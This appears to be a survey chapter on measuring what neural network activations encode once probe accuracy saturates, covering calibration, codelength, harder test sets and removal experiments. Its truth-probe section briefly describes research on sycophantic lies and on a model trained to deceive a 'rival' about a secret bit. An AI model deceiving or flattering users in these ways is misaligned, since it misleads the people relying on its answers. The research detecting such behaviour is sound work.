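The simplest way to recalibrate a probe is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by a positive number T. The researcher chooses T to minimise the log loss on held-out examples. The label with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For layer A, a temperature of 1.77 shrinks the logits from 6.91 to 3.89, which lowers the confidence from 99.9% to 98% and the log loss from 0.201 to 0.141 bits.

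Berta and colleagues recommend also adding an offset if the classes are unbalanced or not centred around zero. An offset moves the decision boundary, so it can change accuracy, but it leaves AUC unchanged on a two-class task.

They also analyse two equally common classes whose activations are normally distributed with the same covariance and opposite means. The refinement loss of a linear probe then depends only on the direction of its weight vector, and choosing the right length for that vector always brings the calibration loss to zero. The average whitened margin determines both the refinement loss and the error rate, so in this model recalibrated log loss, accuracy and whitened margin rank layers in the same order.

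In a related analysis of logistic regression, the weight penalty that minimised calibration loss generally did not minimise refinement loss. Choosing the penalty by recalibrated loss and then recalibrating reduced the final log loss by up to 25%. The settings that give a probe the lowest raw loss may therefore not be the best for comparing layers.

Log loss in bits is also an upper bound on the error rate, because each error adds at least 1 bit to the total loss, however many labels there are. A log loss of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees at least 99% accuracy. High accuracy does not guarantee a low log loss, since a perfectly accurate probe for K labels can have a log loss of almost log₂ K bits.

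### Near-perfect ranking with poor calibration

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied four language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted an arithmetic mistake into the reasoning and found that the models often gave the correct final answer without correcting the mistake in writing. For 1,000 maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, they paired a run of this kind with an ordinary run that also ended in the correct answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of run apart.

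AUC was close to 1.0 at most depths in all four models. Calibration error was high in the early layers and fell considerably towards the middle. On problems from a different dataset, MATH500, it was more erratic, with sharp spikes at some layers. At the best layer for each model, the results were:

| Model | Layer | GSM8K: AUC | GSM8K: ECE | MATH500: AUC | MATH500: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
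| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| R1-8B | 31 | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| R1-14B | 28 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.012 |
| R1-32B | 38 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.008 |

If the AUC is exactly 1 on a set of examples, recalibration can bring the log loss on those examples as close to zero as desired. Any calibration error at such a layer therefore comes from the fit of the probe, and is not evidence that the middle layers represent the difference more clearly.

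Activation scale could explain much of the pattern. Phan and colleagues trained every probe for 100 epochs with the same initial learning rate, and they don't mention rescaling the activations. In OLMo-2 1B, activations grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. If two layers differed by that factor and their probes had the same weights, a confidence of 99% in the later layer would correspond to 64% in the earlier one. If both probes were perfectly accurate, the calibration error would be 1 percentage point in the later layer and 36 in the earlier one. A narrow margin relative to activation scale could also lower confidence, because the probe would need larger weights to reach the same confidence. The early layers may therefore differ in a way that matters, but calibration error cannot show whether they do. Recalibrating each probe and repeating the comparison on rescaled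 activations would help separate these explanations.

Other studies show that different probes of the same model can differ in calibration. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecasts would be correct. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily were persistently overconfident. Probes that used how activations vary together across tokens had similar AUC but were much better calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes with hidden layers had substantially higher calibration error than linear probes when both were trained on 600 examples per domain, and attributes this to overfitting.

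Raw scores can also hide differences between probes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.198 and a probe with hidden layers had a score of 0.202, although the latter had the lower calibration error. Recalibration lowered the scores to 0.184 and 0.196, tripling the linear probe's lead.

Calibration may also worsen on new data even when ranking barely changes. Phan and colleagues trained a second set of probes to classify runs by whether they recovered from the inserted mistake. For R1-14B, AUC was 0.886 on GSM8K and 0.878 on MATH500, but calibration error rose from 0.073 to 0.253.

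### Log loss above the label entropy

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of a vision-language model that generates a series of internal vectors between processing an image and answering a question about it. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer (A to D) from the activations the model uses to produce its answer. They used the 191 questions of V*Bench, a test of finding details in cluttered images.

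The label entropy is 1.267 nats. In the table, the estimated information is the label entropy minus the log loss, and the log loss at constant confidence is what each probe would score if its confidence always equalled its accuracy. All losses are in nats:

| Version | Probe accuracy | Log loss | Estimated information | Log loss at constant confidence | V*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
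| Baseline | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.116 | 0.958 | 70.2% |
| Noise added in training | 66.0% | 1.307 | −0.040 | 1.015 | 71.7% |
| Vector supervision dropped midway | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.145 | 1.034 | 69.6% |
| Two-stage vectors | 50.2% | 1.954 | −0.687 | 1.240 | 57.1% |
| Three-stage vectors | 48.7% | 1.935 | −0.668 | 1.256 | 57.1% |

For the version trained with noise, the probe is right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 37% for always choosing A. Yet its log loss is higher than the label entropy, so the estimated information is negative. Giving every prediction the same confidence would raise the estimate to 0.25 nats.

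This probe's log loss is more likely to come from overconfidence than from accurate but uncertain predictions. Zhang, Fang and Liang suggest the second explanation, and say that training with noise may have made the activations smoother. But each probe had 2,048 inputs and only about 153 training examples, so it could probably fit its training labels perfectly and become far too confident on new questions. A constant confidence of about 92.5% would produce the same log loss. The two multi-stage versions are certainly overconfident, because their losses exceed the 1.386 nats that a probe would get by giving all four answers equal probability.

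Across the five versions, the correlation with V*Bench accuracy was +0.980 for probe accuracy, −0.963 for log loss and only +0.58 for estimated information. The last correlation is low because Zhang, Fang and Liang set negative estimates to zero, which gives the version with the best V*Bench score the same value as the two worst. Without that step, the estimate is a constant minus the log loss, so its correlation would be +0.963.

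Five versions are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with probe accuracy runs from 0.69 to 0.99, and most of the relationship comes from the gap between the top three versions and the other two. Ranking the top three by log loss reverses their order on V*Bench, although their scores there differ by only about four questions.

### What to report

Researchers who compare layers by log loss should report the recalibrated loss beside the raw one. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend using the difference between the two to diagnose miscalibration. Unlike ECE, this difference requires no bins and is in the same units as the loss. They also suggest dividing log loss by the label entropy, so that a value above 1 means the probe does worse than always predicting the label frequencies. For the version trained with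 noise, this ratio is 1.03.

Recalibration needs examples that the probe was not trained on. A probe that fits its training labels perfectly seems underconfident on those examples, so a temperature chosen on them would make it more confident. The simplest solution is to train the probe on one part of the data, choose the temperature and offset on a second, and compute both losses on a third. With few examples, this can be repeated so that each part is used for each purpose.

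If the probe makes no errors on the second part, the best temperature is zero, and a single error on the third part then makes the log loss infinite. A lower limit on the temperature prevents this. But if probes on several layers separate the held-out examples perfectly, their recalibrated losses will all be close to zero, and differences in raw loss will reflect only the size of the weights and the margins.

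## Harder tests that lower accuracy from the ceiling

The measures described so far score the same test differently. Researchers can also keep accuracy as the score and make the test harder, so that probes start making errors again. They have done this by reducing the probe's training data, removing test items that a probe can solve from memory, and testing on kinds of examples that the probe never saw in training.

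### Less training data

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers. A probe with one hidden layer predicted part-of-speech tags and supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them and on 1% (about 400 sentences). As a baseline, they gave each word its most common tag in the same training data. The table compares their largest language model with an untrained network, using the better of the two LSTM layers in each case. Accuracies are in percent:

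| Task | Training sentences used | Language model | Untrained network | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

The gap on part-of-speech tags grows from 3.1 to 20.3 points, and with 1% of the data the probe on the untrained network does worse than the word baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network preserves the identity of neighbouring words, so that a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained other probes to predict a nearby word from the activations at a given position. These probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one, so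 a clearer record of neighbouring words can't explain why trained networks do better at tagging. The test doesn't directly show what the tagging probes relied on, but memorisation is a plausible explanation.

Cutting the data did much less to separate trained representations from each other. The two layers of the language model scored 96.7% and 96.9% with all the data, and 94.8% and 94.3% with 1% of it. The gap grew only from 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the order reversed.

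The amount of data used can also change the ranking. With all the data, the untrained network scored 93.8% and one of the autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) scored 93.1%. With 1% of the data, the untrained network scored 74.5% and the same autoencoder scored 82.3%. The loss-data curve would show such a reversal.

### Removing items that a probe can memorise

In edge probing, the probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their vectors alone, as in Voita and Titov's seven tasks. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured what share of test items in 17 such datasets a probe could get right by recalling labels from the training data. The share was 97% for part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, 45% for constituents and 3% for relations between nouns.

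They define these items as those with only one label in the training data. That can't be quite right for the tags, because Zhang and Bowman's word baseline would then score at least 97% on the same treebank, and it scores 89.9%. The count probably includes any word that appears in the training data with its test tag.

They then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy whose weights were all random. These are the accuracies of a probe with one hidden layer, in percent. The figures for the full test sets follow from the published accuracies after filtering and the published percentage drops:

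| Task | Items removed | Full test: trained | Full test: random | Filtered: trained | Filtered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities | 87 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Dependency labels | 62 | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Semantic roles | 32 | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Dependency links | 68 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

The trained encoder's lead grows from 14 to 35 points on part-of-speech tags and from 12 to 29 on named entities. It shrinks slightly on dependency links, where the probe decides whether two words are grammatically connected. On a small dataset of difficult pronouns, linear probes stay near 50% for both encoders, so that test is too hard to distinguish them.

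Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that information-theoretic probes might not be necessary, because ordinary accuracy separates trained from random encoders once the test contains no memorisable items. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. BERT already led its random copy by 14 points on the full tagging test, whereas Voita and Titov's untrained ELMo, which kept its word embeddings, was only about 2 points behind the trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not try their filter on a pair that close. The filter also works against memorisation by design. If it removes every word that occurred in training with the correct tag, a recalled tag is always wrong for the familiar words that remain.

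They also make a theoretical argument from the formula (k/2) log₂ n, which gives the number of bits needed to encode a model with k parameters. With the same probe and the same number of labels, this number is identical for both encoders, so comparing codelengths should add nothing to comparing how well the probes fit. But the formula fails even for a linear probe. On BERT, it gives about 340 kbits for the parameters alone, more than three times the length of Voita and Titov's entire online code for the tags on ELMo's first layer. Zhang and Bowman's results also show that the same probe can learn at very different speeds from two networks, and codelength includes that difference.

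So a filtered test can replace codelength for showing that training made a difference. Codelength also showed this on the unfiltered tasks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used only the top layer, so it is unknown whether a filtered test can rank the layers of a trained model. They limit their conclusion to large datasets and do not present it as a criticism of information-theoretic probing in general.

Filtering also makes comparisons less precise. On a smaller treebank of web text, it widened RoBERTa's lead over BERT in tagging from 1.4 to 4.4 points but left only about a tenth of the 25,097 test words. If errors are independent, the lead fell from about 7.5 standard errors to about 4, so the evidence for a difference became weaker.

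### Testing on an unseen construction

Accuracy on the moral-wording probe for OLMo-2 1B saturated early in training, partly because the test sentences can often be classified from single words. A classifier that only counts words reaches 86% on them. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which the action stays the same and one or two mild words change its moral sense. In one pair, for example, someone lies to their parents either to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The pairs avoid 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder", and the two sentences in each pair share at least 60% of their content words.

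The pairs come in four constructions of 50 each, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. A classifier using only word counts still reaches 63% accuracy when the training and test pairs come from the same constructions, because a word like "humiliate" can recur. The main test therefore uses three constructions for training and the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words, for testing.

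On the final model, the probe averaged 84.8% accuracy on the unseen construction, with a range of 80% to 91%. The word-count classifier scored 59.8%. The probe's average was only one point below the 85.8% it scored on new pairs from familiar constructions. On the role pairs, where word counts helped least, it still transferred with 81% accuracy.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral sense from context. The word-count baseline is too weak to establish this, because it treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated. A probe on ordinary word embeddings could learn that some words are pleasant and others unpleasant, and apply this to a new construction without combining their meanings. Running the same test on OLMo's embedding layer would measure how much of the 25-point lead remains. The probe does best in the middle layers, which is some evidence that context contributes.

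The test also separates more checkpoints than the original one, on which probe accuracy had levelled off by step 4,000. Accuracy on the unseen construction rose from 55% before training to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000. It then barely moved, reaching 83% at step 36,000. With 400 test sentences, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so slow changes could have gone unnoticed.

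A plateau below 100% is also hard to interpret. On familiar constructions, accuracy averaged over all layers levelled off at 77%, as did the accuracy of a probe for grammatical errors. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this could be a limit of the model or of the probe, which averages the word vectors and so loses their order. He proposes repeating the test on larger models, but those also give the probe more dimensions to use. Testing the same model with a probe that keeps the word order would be a more direct check.

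### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Probes that classify statements as true or false often score almost perfectly on data similar to their training data and much worse on other data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The AUC was close to 1 from layer 4 onwards. When they tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

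This test distinguishes layers that look identical on the familiar statements. An AUC of 0 means the probe ranks nearly every true statement below the false ones, as would happen if it only detected whether the city and the country belong together. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explains about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that does not reverse explains about 10%. At layer 12 each explains about a third, and in later layers the non-reversing one dominates.

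Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar fall in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes reached an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes for definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical truth worked well on one another's data. Their AUC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on every kind, including sycophantic lies, so the information was present and the original probes had learned directions that missed it.

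Probes seem to need training on the kind of data they will be tested on. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probed for whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but not to biology or maths, even when trained on the other six datasets.

Ying and colleagues predicted the transfer scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from the similarity of two probes' weight vectors, weighted by the covariance of the test activations. This similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' logits on the test examples. A transfer score therefore mostly measures how closely one probe agrees with another trained on the new data. This agreement can differ between layers even if both properties are perfectly readable in each layer.

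### What a lower score can mean

Transfer can also depend on which boundary the probe happened to learn. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit that they were supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either.

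Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one version of the prompt. One probe was trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006, while one trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ambiguous labels, but it shows that a probe could still read the bit from the activations.

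When accuracy is saturated, many boundaries can fit the training data perfectly, so comparisons between saturated layers are particularly at risk of mistaking a badly placed boundary for missing information. Retraining the probe on the new data helps tell the two apart. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with statements altered by typos, changes in word order or translation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 for the original statements and fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Because the probes had trained on text altered in the same way, a mismatch between training and test data cannot explain the fall. Some of it may still come from typos and poor translations that obscure what a statement means.

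However, retraining can return accuracy to the ceiling. In the OpenCoder study, Wilam replaced the contrast between code and comments with a finer one, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension. Probes scored 68 to 75% on the untrained network, but their median accuracy was 99.9% at the first trained checkpoint and at every later one tested.

A task hard enough to keep accuracy below the ceiling may no longer test the same property. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of only 0.82 at layer 25. The probe's score depends both on whether the model has counted the cities and on how clearly the model represents truth, so a layer could score higher only because the counting has progressed further there.

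## Whether the measures agree and what they predict

Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo is a good test of whether the measures agree, because three groups have scored the same two layers in different ways. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy and selectivity, Voita and Titov measured codelength, and Whitney and colleagues measured surplus description length and ε sample complexity for a target loss of 0.1 nats. Only selectivity favours layer 2:

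| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer | Probe | Data scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 | Linear | Development set |
| Selectivity | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | 2 | Linear | Development set |
| Online codelength | 96 kbits | 115 kbits | 1 | Two hidden layers | 950,028 training labels |
| Surplus description length | 2,765 nats | 7,070 nats | 1 | Two hidden layers | Up to 474,838 labels |
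| ε sample complexity | 237,967 words | 474,838 words | 1 | Two hidden layers | Up to 474,838 labels |

Differences in probes and data between the rows do not explain the disagreement. Voita and Titov also trained their own probe on the control task, and their test accuracies give a selectivity of 5.6 points for layer 1 and 7.9 for layer 2. The same probe design gives a shorter codelength for layer 1, so the two measures still rank the layers differently.

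The disagreement comes from the random tags, which affect only selectivity. Voita and Titov's probe is 0.2 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 when predicting the real tags, and 2.5 points less accurate when predicting the random ones.

The agreement among the other measures is weaker evidence than it appears from the four matching rows. Codelength, surplus description length and sample complexity all summarise the same loss-data curve, so they will usually agree when one layer's curve lies below the other's. Whitney and colleagues also reused Voita and Titov's code, so their result is closer to a repetition of the same experiment than to an independent test. They found a codelength 24% longer for layer 2, compared with 20% in the original.

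The size of a gap can also mislead. Layer 2's surplus is 2.6 times layer 1's, while its codelength is only 1.2 times as long, because the surplus leaves out most of the loss that the two layers share. In absolute terms, the gap in surplus (4,305 nats) is smaller than the gap in codelength (12,820 nats). The gap in accuracy also looks larger when expressed as a ratio of errors, since the linear probe makes 21% more errors on layer 2. The important comparison is between each gap and the variation across repeated runs. By that standard, codelength did better than accuracy, whose ranking of the two layers changed with the random seed.

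### Agreement on other tasks

Selectivity is not always higher on layer 2. On dependency edges, where accuracy is further from the ceiling, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe was less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, by 5.2 points on the real task and 4.7 on the control. Its selectivity was therefore slightly higher on layer 1, at 6.7 against 6.2. The probe with a hidden layer lost 3.0 points on the real task and 5.4 on the control, so its selectivity was higher on layer 2, at 1.4 against −1.0. The bilinear probe is an exception to Hewitt and Liang's statement that layer 2 is more selective for all their probes.

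Accuracy and the online code agree more often. They favour the same ELMo layer in all seven of Voita and Titov's edge-probing tasks.

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) also found that codelength and edge-probing scores followed a similar trend across models trained on different amounts of text. Most of the fall in codelength came within the first 100 million words. But the part of the code attributed to the probe was generally shortest for randomly initialised models, because a probe that can extract almost nothing has little to learn. A short probe code is therefore a good sign only if the code for the labels is also short.

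Few studies seem to compare several measures on one current language model. Recent studies mostly pair accuracy with a single alternative, such as selectivity (Li and Subramani), critical noise (Reblitz-Richardson) or the margin (Wilam). Pagani and colleagues compared accuracy with codelength when accuracy was near its ceiling, but they used a time-series model, and both measures were flat across its decoder blocks. We therefore can't tell whether codelength and a scale-corrected margin would rank the layers of a recent language model in the same order.

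### Limits, confounds and costs

Only some of the measures have a ceiling of their own, and they also differ in what can change their values while the encoding of the property stays the same. Lower values are better for the codelengths, surplus, sample complexity, calibration error and log loss.

| Measure | Best possible value | Can it vary at 100% accuracy? | What else affects it | Cost per layer |
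|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | No | Label balance, probe capacity | One probe |
| Selectivity | 100 points minus chance accuracy on the control | Yes, through control accuracy only | How easily a probe can identify the word, poor training | Two probes |
| Online codelength | The cost of the first block | Yes | Number and order of labels, block sizes, training procedure | About ten probes on growing subsets |
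| Variational codelength | Close to 0 bits | Yes | Prior on the weights, activation scale | One probe with a distribution over its weights |
| Surplus description length | 0 | Yes | Target loss, variety of the training data | Dozens of probes |
| ε sample complexity | The smallest training size tested | Yes | Target loss, spacing of the training sizes | The same probes as for surplus |
| Usable information | The label entropy | No, if the probe's confidence has no limit | Choice of probe family, label balance, overfitting | One probe and the label frequencies |
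| Signed margin | No limit, unless whitening imposes one | Yes | Activation scale, number of dimensions, weight penalty | One linear probe |
| Critical noise | No limit, apart from the largest noise level tested | Yes | The same as for the margin, and the accuracy threshold | One linear probe, tested at several noise levels |
| Calibration error | 0 | Yes | Size of the probe's weights, size of the test set | One probe |
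| Recalibrated log loss | 0 | Hardly | Overfitting, number of examples used to recalibrate | One probe and extra held-out examples |

The online code requires training ten probes, but this takes about as much compute as training one ordinary probe if every probe trains for the same number of epochs. Voita and Titov's training sets roughly double in size each time, so together they add up to about one full dataset. The variational code needs only one probe, but Voita and Titov trained it for 200 epochs, while Hewitt and Liang's default limit was about 40.

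Loss-data curves take more work because they require repeated draws of the training set. Whitney and colleagues used 20 training sizes and eight seeds for each MNIST representation, or 160 probes. For each ELMo layer they used ten sizes and four seeds, then as many as ten more sizes around the point where the loss crossed the target. No experiment took more than an hour on a four-GPU server, so computing time is rarely a good reason to report accuracy alone.

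### Which features a fine-tuned model relies on

A measure is more useful if it also predicts something outside the probe. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether codelength predicts which features a language model relies on after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task).

They built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each one, a grammatical rule determines the label, and a simpler shortcut usually gives the same answer. For example, English allows "ever" after "no", as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned." A model could learn this rule, or it could check whether the sentence contains a negative word. The shortcut fails on "The student who was not wrong ever resigned," which contains "not" but is ungrammatical.

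In the original 2,000 training sentences, the rule and the shortcut either both held or both failed, so a model could use either one. Lovering and colleagues then introduced counterexamples, where the shortcut holds but the rule does not, at rates from 0 to 50%. For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99. They expected this rate to be lower when the rule was easy to learn relative to the shortcut, and they measured this relative ease as the shortcut's online codelength divided by the rule's.

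The table gives the Spearman correlations with the required rate of counterexamples:

| Model | Ratio of codelengths | Shortcut's codelength alone | Rule's codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio predicted the required rate in all four models. Accuracy could not have predicted it for BERT and T5, because both scored over 99% on every rule when tested on it in isolation. This is some of the best evidence that codelength can capture an important difference after accuracy has saturated.

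But the table also shows that the rule's own codelength was a poor predictor. In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, most of the correlation came from the shortcut. The harder the shortcut was to learn, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. A researcher who measured only how well a model encodes the rule could not have predicted well whether the fine-tuned model would use it.

Lovering and colleagues computed each codelength by training the whole model, rather than a probe on frozen activations. The codelength therefore measures how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature, and they used it to predict which of two competing features fine-tuning picks up. The result is useful, but it does not show that a probe on frozen activations would predict the same thing.

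The differences between models are also uncertain. With 20 datasets, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.58 to −0.93 for a correlation of −0.82, and −0.31 to −0.86 for one of −0.67. When Lovering and colleagues replaced codelength with the area under the validation loss curve, the order of the two models reversed, with correlations of −0.64 for BERT and −0.81 for T5. The datasets share three grammatical constructions and a few kinds of shortcut, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones would.

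They also tested the idea in a simpler setting, training a small LSTM from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the rule was whether it contained a 1, the rule's code took 0.29 kbits, and the model learned the rule even when only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the code took 398 kbits, and the model kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples were common. A uniform code for these 200,000 labels would take only 200 kbits. The 398-kbit code is longer because of overfitting on the early blocks, so its exact length means little, but the harder rule does have the longer code.

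Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that easier extraction causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends their result to models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured the codelength of two shortcuts, overlapping words and negation, in models trained with methods meant to reduce their reliance on such shortcuts. These methods made the shortcuts easier to extract. A short code for a feature in a fine-tuned model is therefore not a reliable sign that the model depends on that feature.

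### Predicting accuracy after fine-tuning

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tested whether ordinary probe accuracies can predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. They used five pretrained language models and 20 damaged copies, made by training four of the five on scrambled text. They trained probes on each of the 12 layers for seven properties, such as verb tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. They used linear regression on the probe accuracies to predict each model's fine-tuned accuracy on six tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

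The best combinations of three probe accuracies reduced the prediction error by 42 to 81%, compared with a regression on random numbers. These figures are probably too optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues reported the best of 95,284 possible combinations for each task (any three of 84 probe accuracies). They did not run a similar search over random numbers, which would also have found some combinations that happened to fit 25 models well.

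The choice of probes was also unstable. When the probing data was reduced from 1,200 to 400 examples per class, only two of the 18 probe accuracies chosen for the six tasks were chosen again for the same task. The average error reduction stayed about the same, going from 66% to 68%.

Without that search, using all 12 layers for a single property reduced the error by 38 to 43% on average. The comparison still favors the probes, because the baseline, a regression on 12 random numbers, overfits with only about 20 models to train on. Most of the models were also damaged copies, so the probes may have mainly detected how damaged each one was. That would help with spotting a failed training run, but less with choosing between two good models.

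Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate probes were not always the best predictors of fine-tuned accuracy. They also warn that the layers that best predict fine-tuned accuracy may not be the ones where probes score highest. They did not test selectivity, codelength or margins, so their study does not show whether any of these would predict it better.

Probing is appealing in practice because it takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours to record the activations and 1.3 CPU hours to train the probes. But Whitney and colleagues cite one earlier study of image models in which linear-probe accuracy was largely uncorrelated with accuracy when labels were scarce, and another in which it did not predict how well representations transferred to other tasks.

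### Why a good score does not show that the model uses the information

All these measures depend only on the activations at one layer, the labels and the probe. Suppose two networks have identical activations at layer 10, but only one network's later layers use the direction that encodes a property. Each measure will give both networks the same score. Even critical noise does not distinguish them, because the researcher adds the noise to the probe's input without changing the network's own computation.

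To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the model does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) did this with BERT. The method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats both steps until new probes do no better than a baseline. The altered activations then go to the part of BERT that predicts words. If the predictions barely change, BERT probably did not need the removed information for that task.

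Elazar and colleagues found that probe performance on a property was not correlated with how much BERT's predictions suffered when that property was removed. They take this as a reason to distrust claims about a model's behaviour that rest only on probing.

Removing a property can also take away other information that lies along the same directions, so a drop in performance may have another cause. Removal can also miss information that the model encodes non-linearly or that later layers recover from elsewhere, so a small effect does not prove that the model had no use for the property.

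Pagani and colleagues ran a removal experiment where probe accuracy was already saturated. They wanted to know whether Chronos uses the distinction between low and high frequencies when it continues a sine wave. They removed this distinction with LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while leaving a linear probe nothing to learn about the label. They then compared the main frequency of the model's output with that of the input. The error is the root mean square difference in Hz:

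| Where they removed the distinction | Original probe accuracy | Error (Hz) | Change (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 137.71 | – |
| First decoder block | Near 100% | 137.55 | −0.16 |
| Second decoder block | Near 100% | 137.98 | +0.27 |
| Third decoder block | Near 100% | 138.57 | +0.86 |
| Fourth decoder block | Near 100% | 139.92 | +2.21 |
| Output layer | 95.7% on average | 134.25 | −3.46 |
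| All five places | – | 140.11 | +2.40 |

The four decoder blocks had almost the same accuracy and codelength, but removal had quite different effects. It did the most harm in the fourth block and slightly reduced the error in the first. The largest change was an improvement at the output layer, where the probes had done worst.

The pattern across the blocks does not necessarily mean that the fourth relies on the distinction most. After a removal in the first block, three more blocks can recover the information from the encoder, the part of Chronos that reads the input, whereas only the output layer remains after a removal in the fourth. Pagani and colleagues suggest similar compensation to explain the uneven effects.

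The experiment is also a weak test of use, because the unmodified model already forecast badly. Guessing 126 Hz, the middle of the range, for every wave would give an error of about 72 Hz, roughly half the model's 138 Hz. A change of 2 or 3 Hz in such a large error is weak evidence about how the model makes its successful forecasts. Repeating the test below about 25 Hz, where the forecasts were accurate, would be more informative, especially with a control that removes an unrelated direction.
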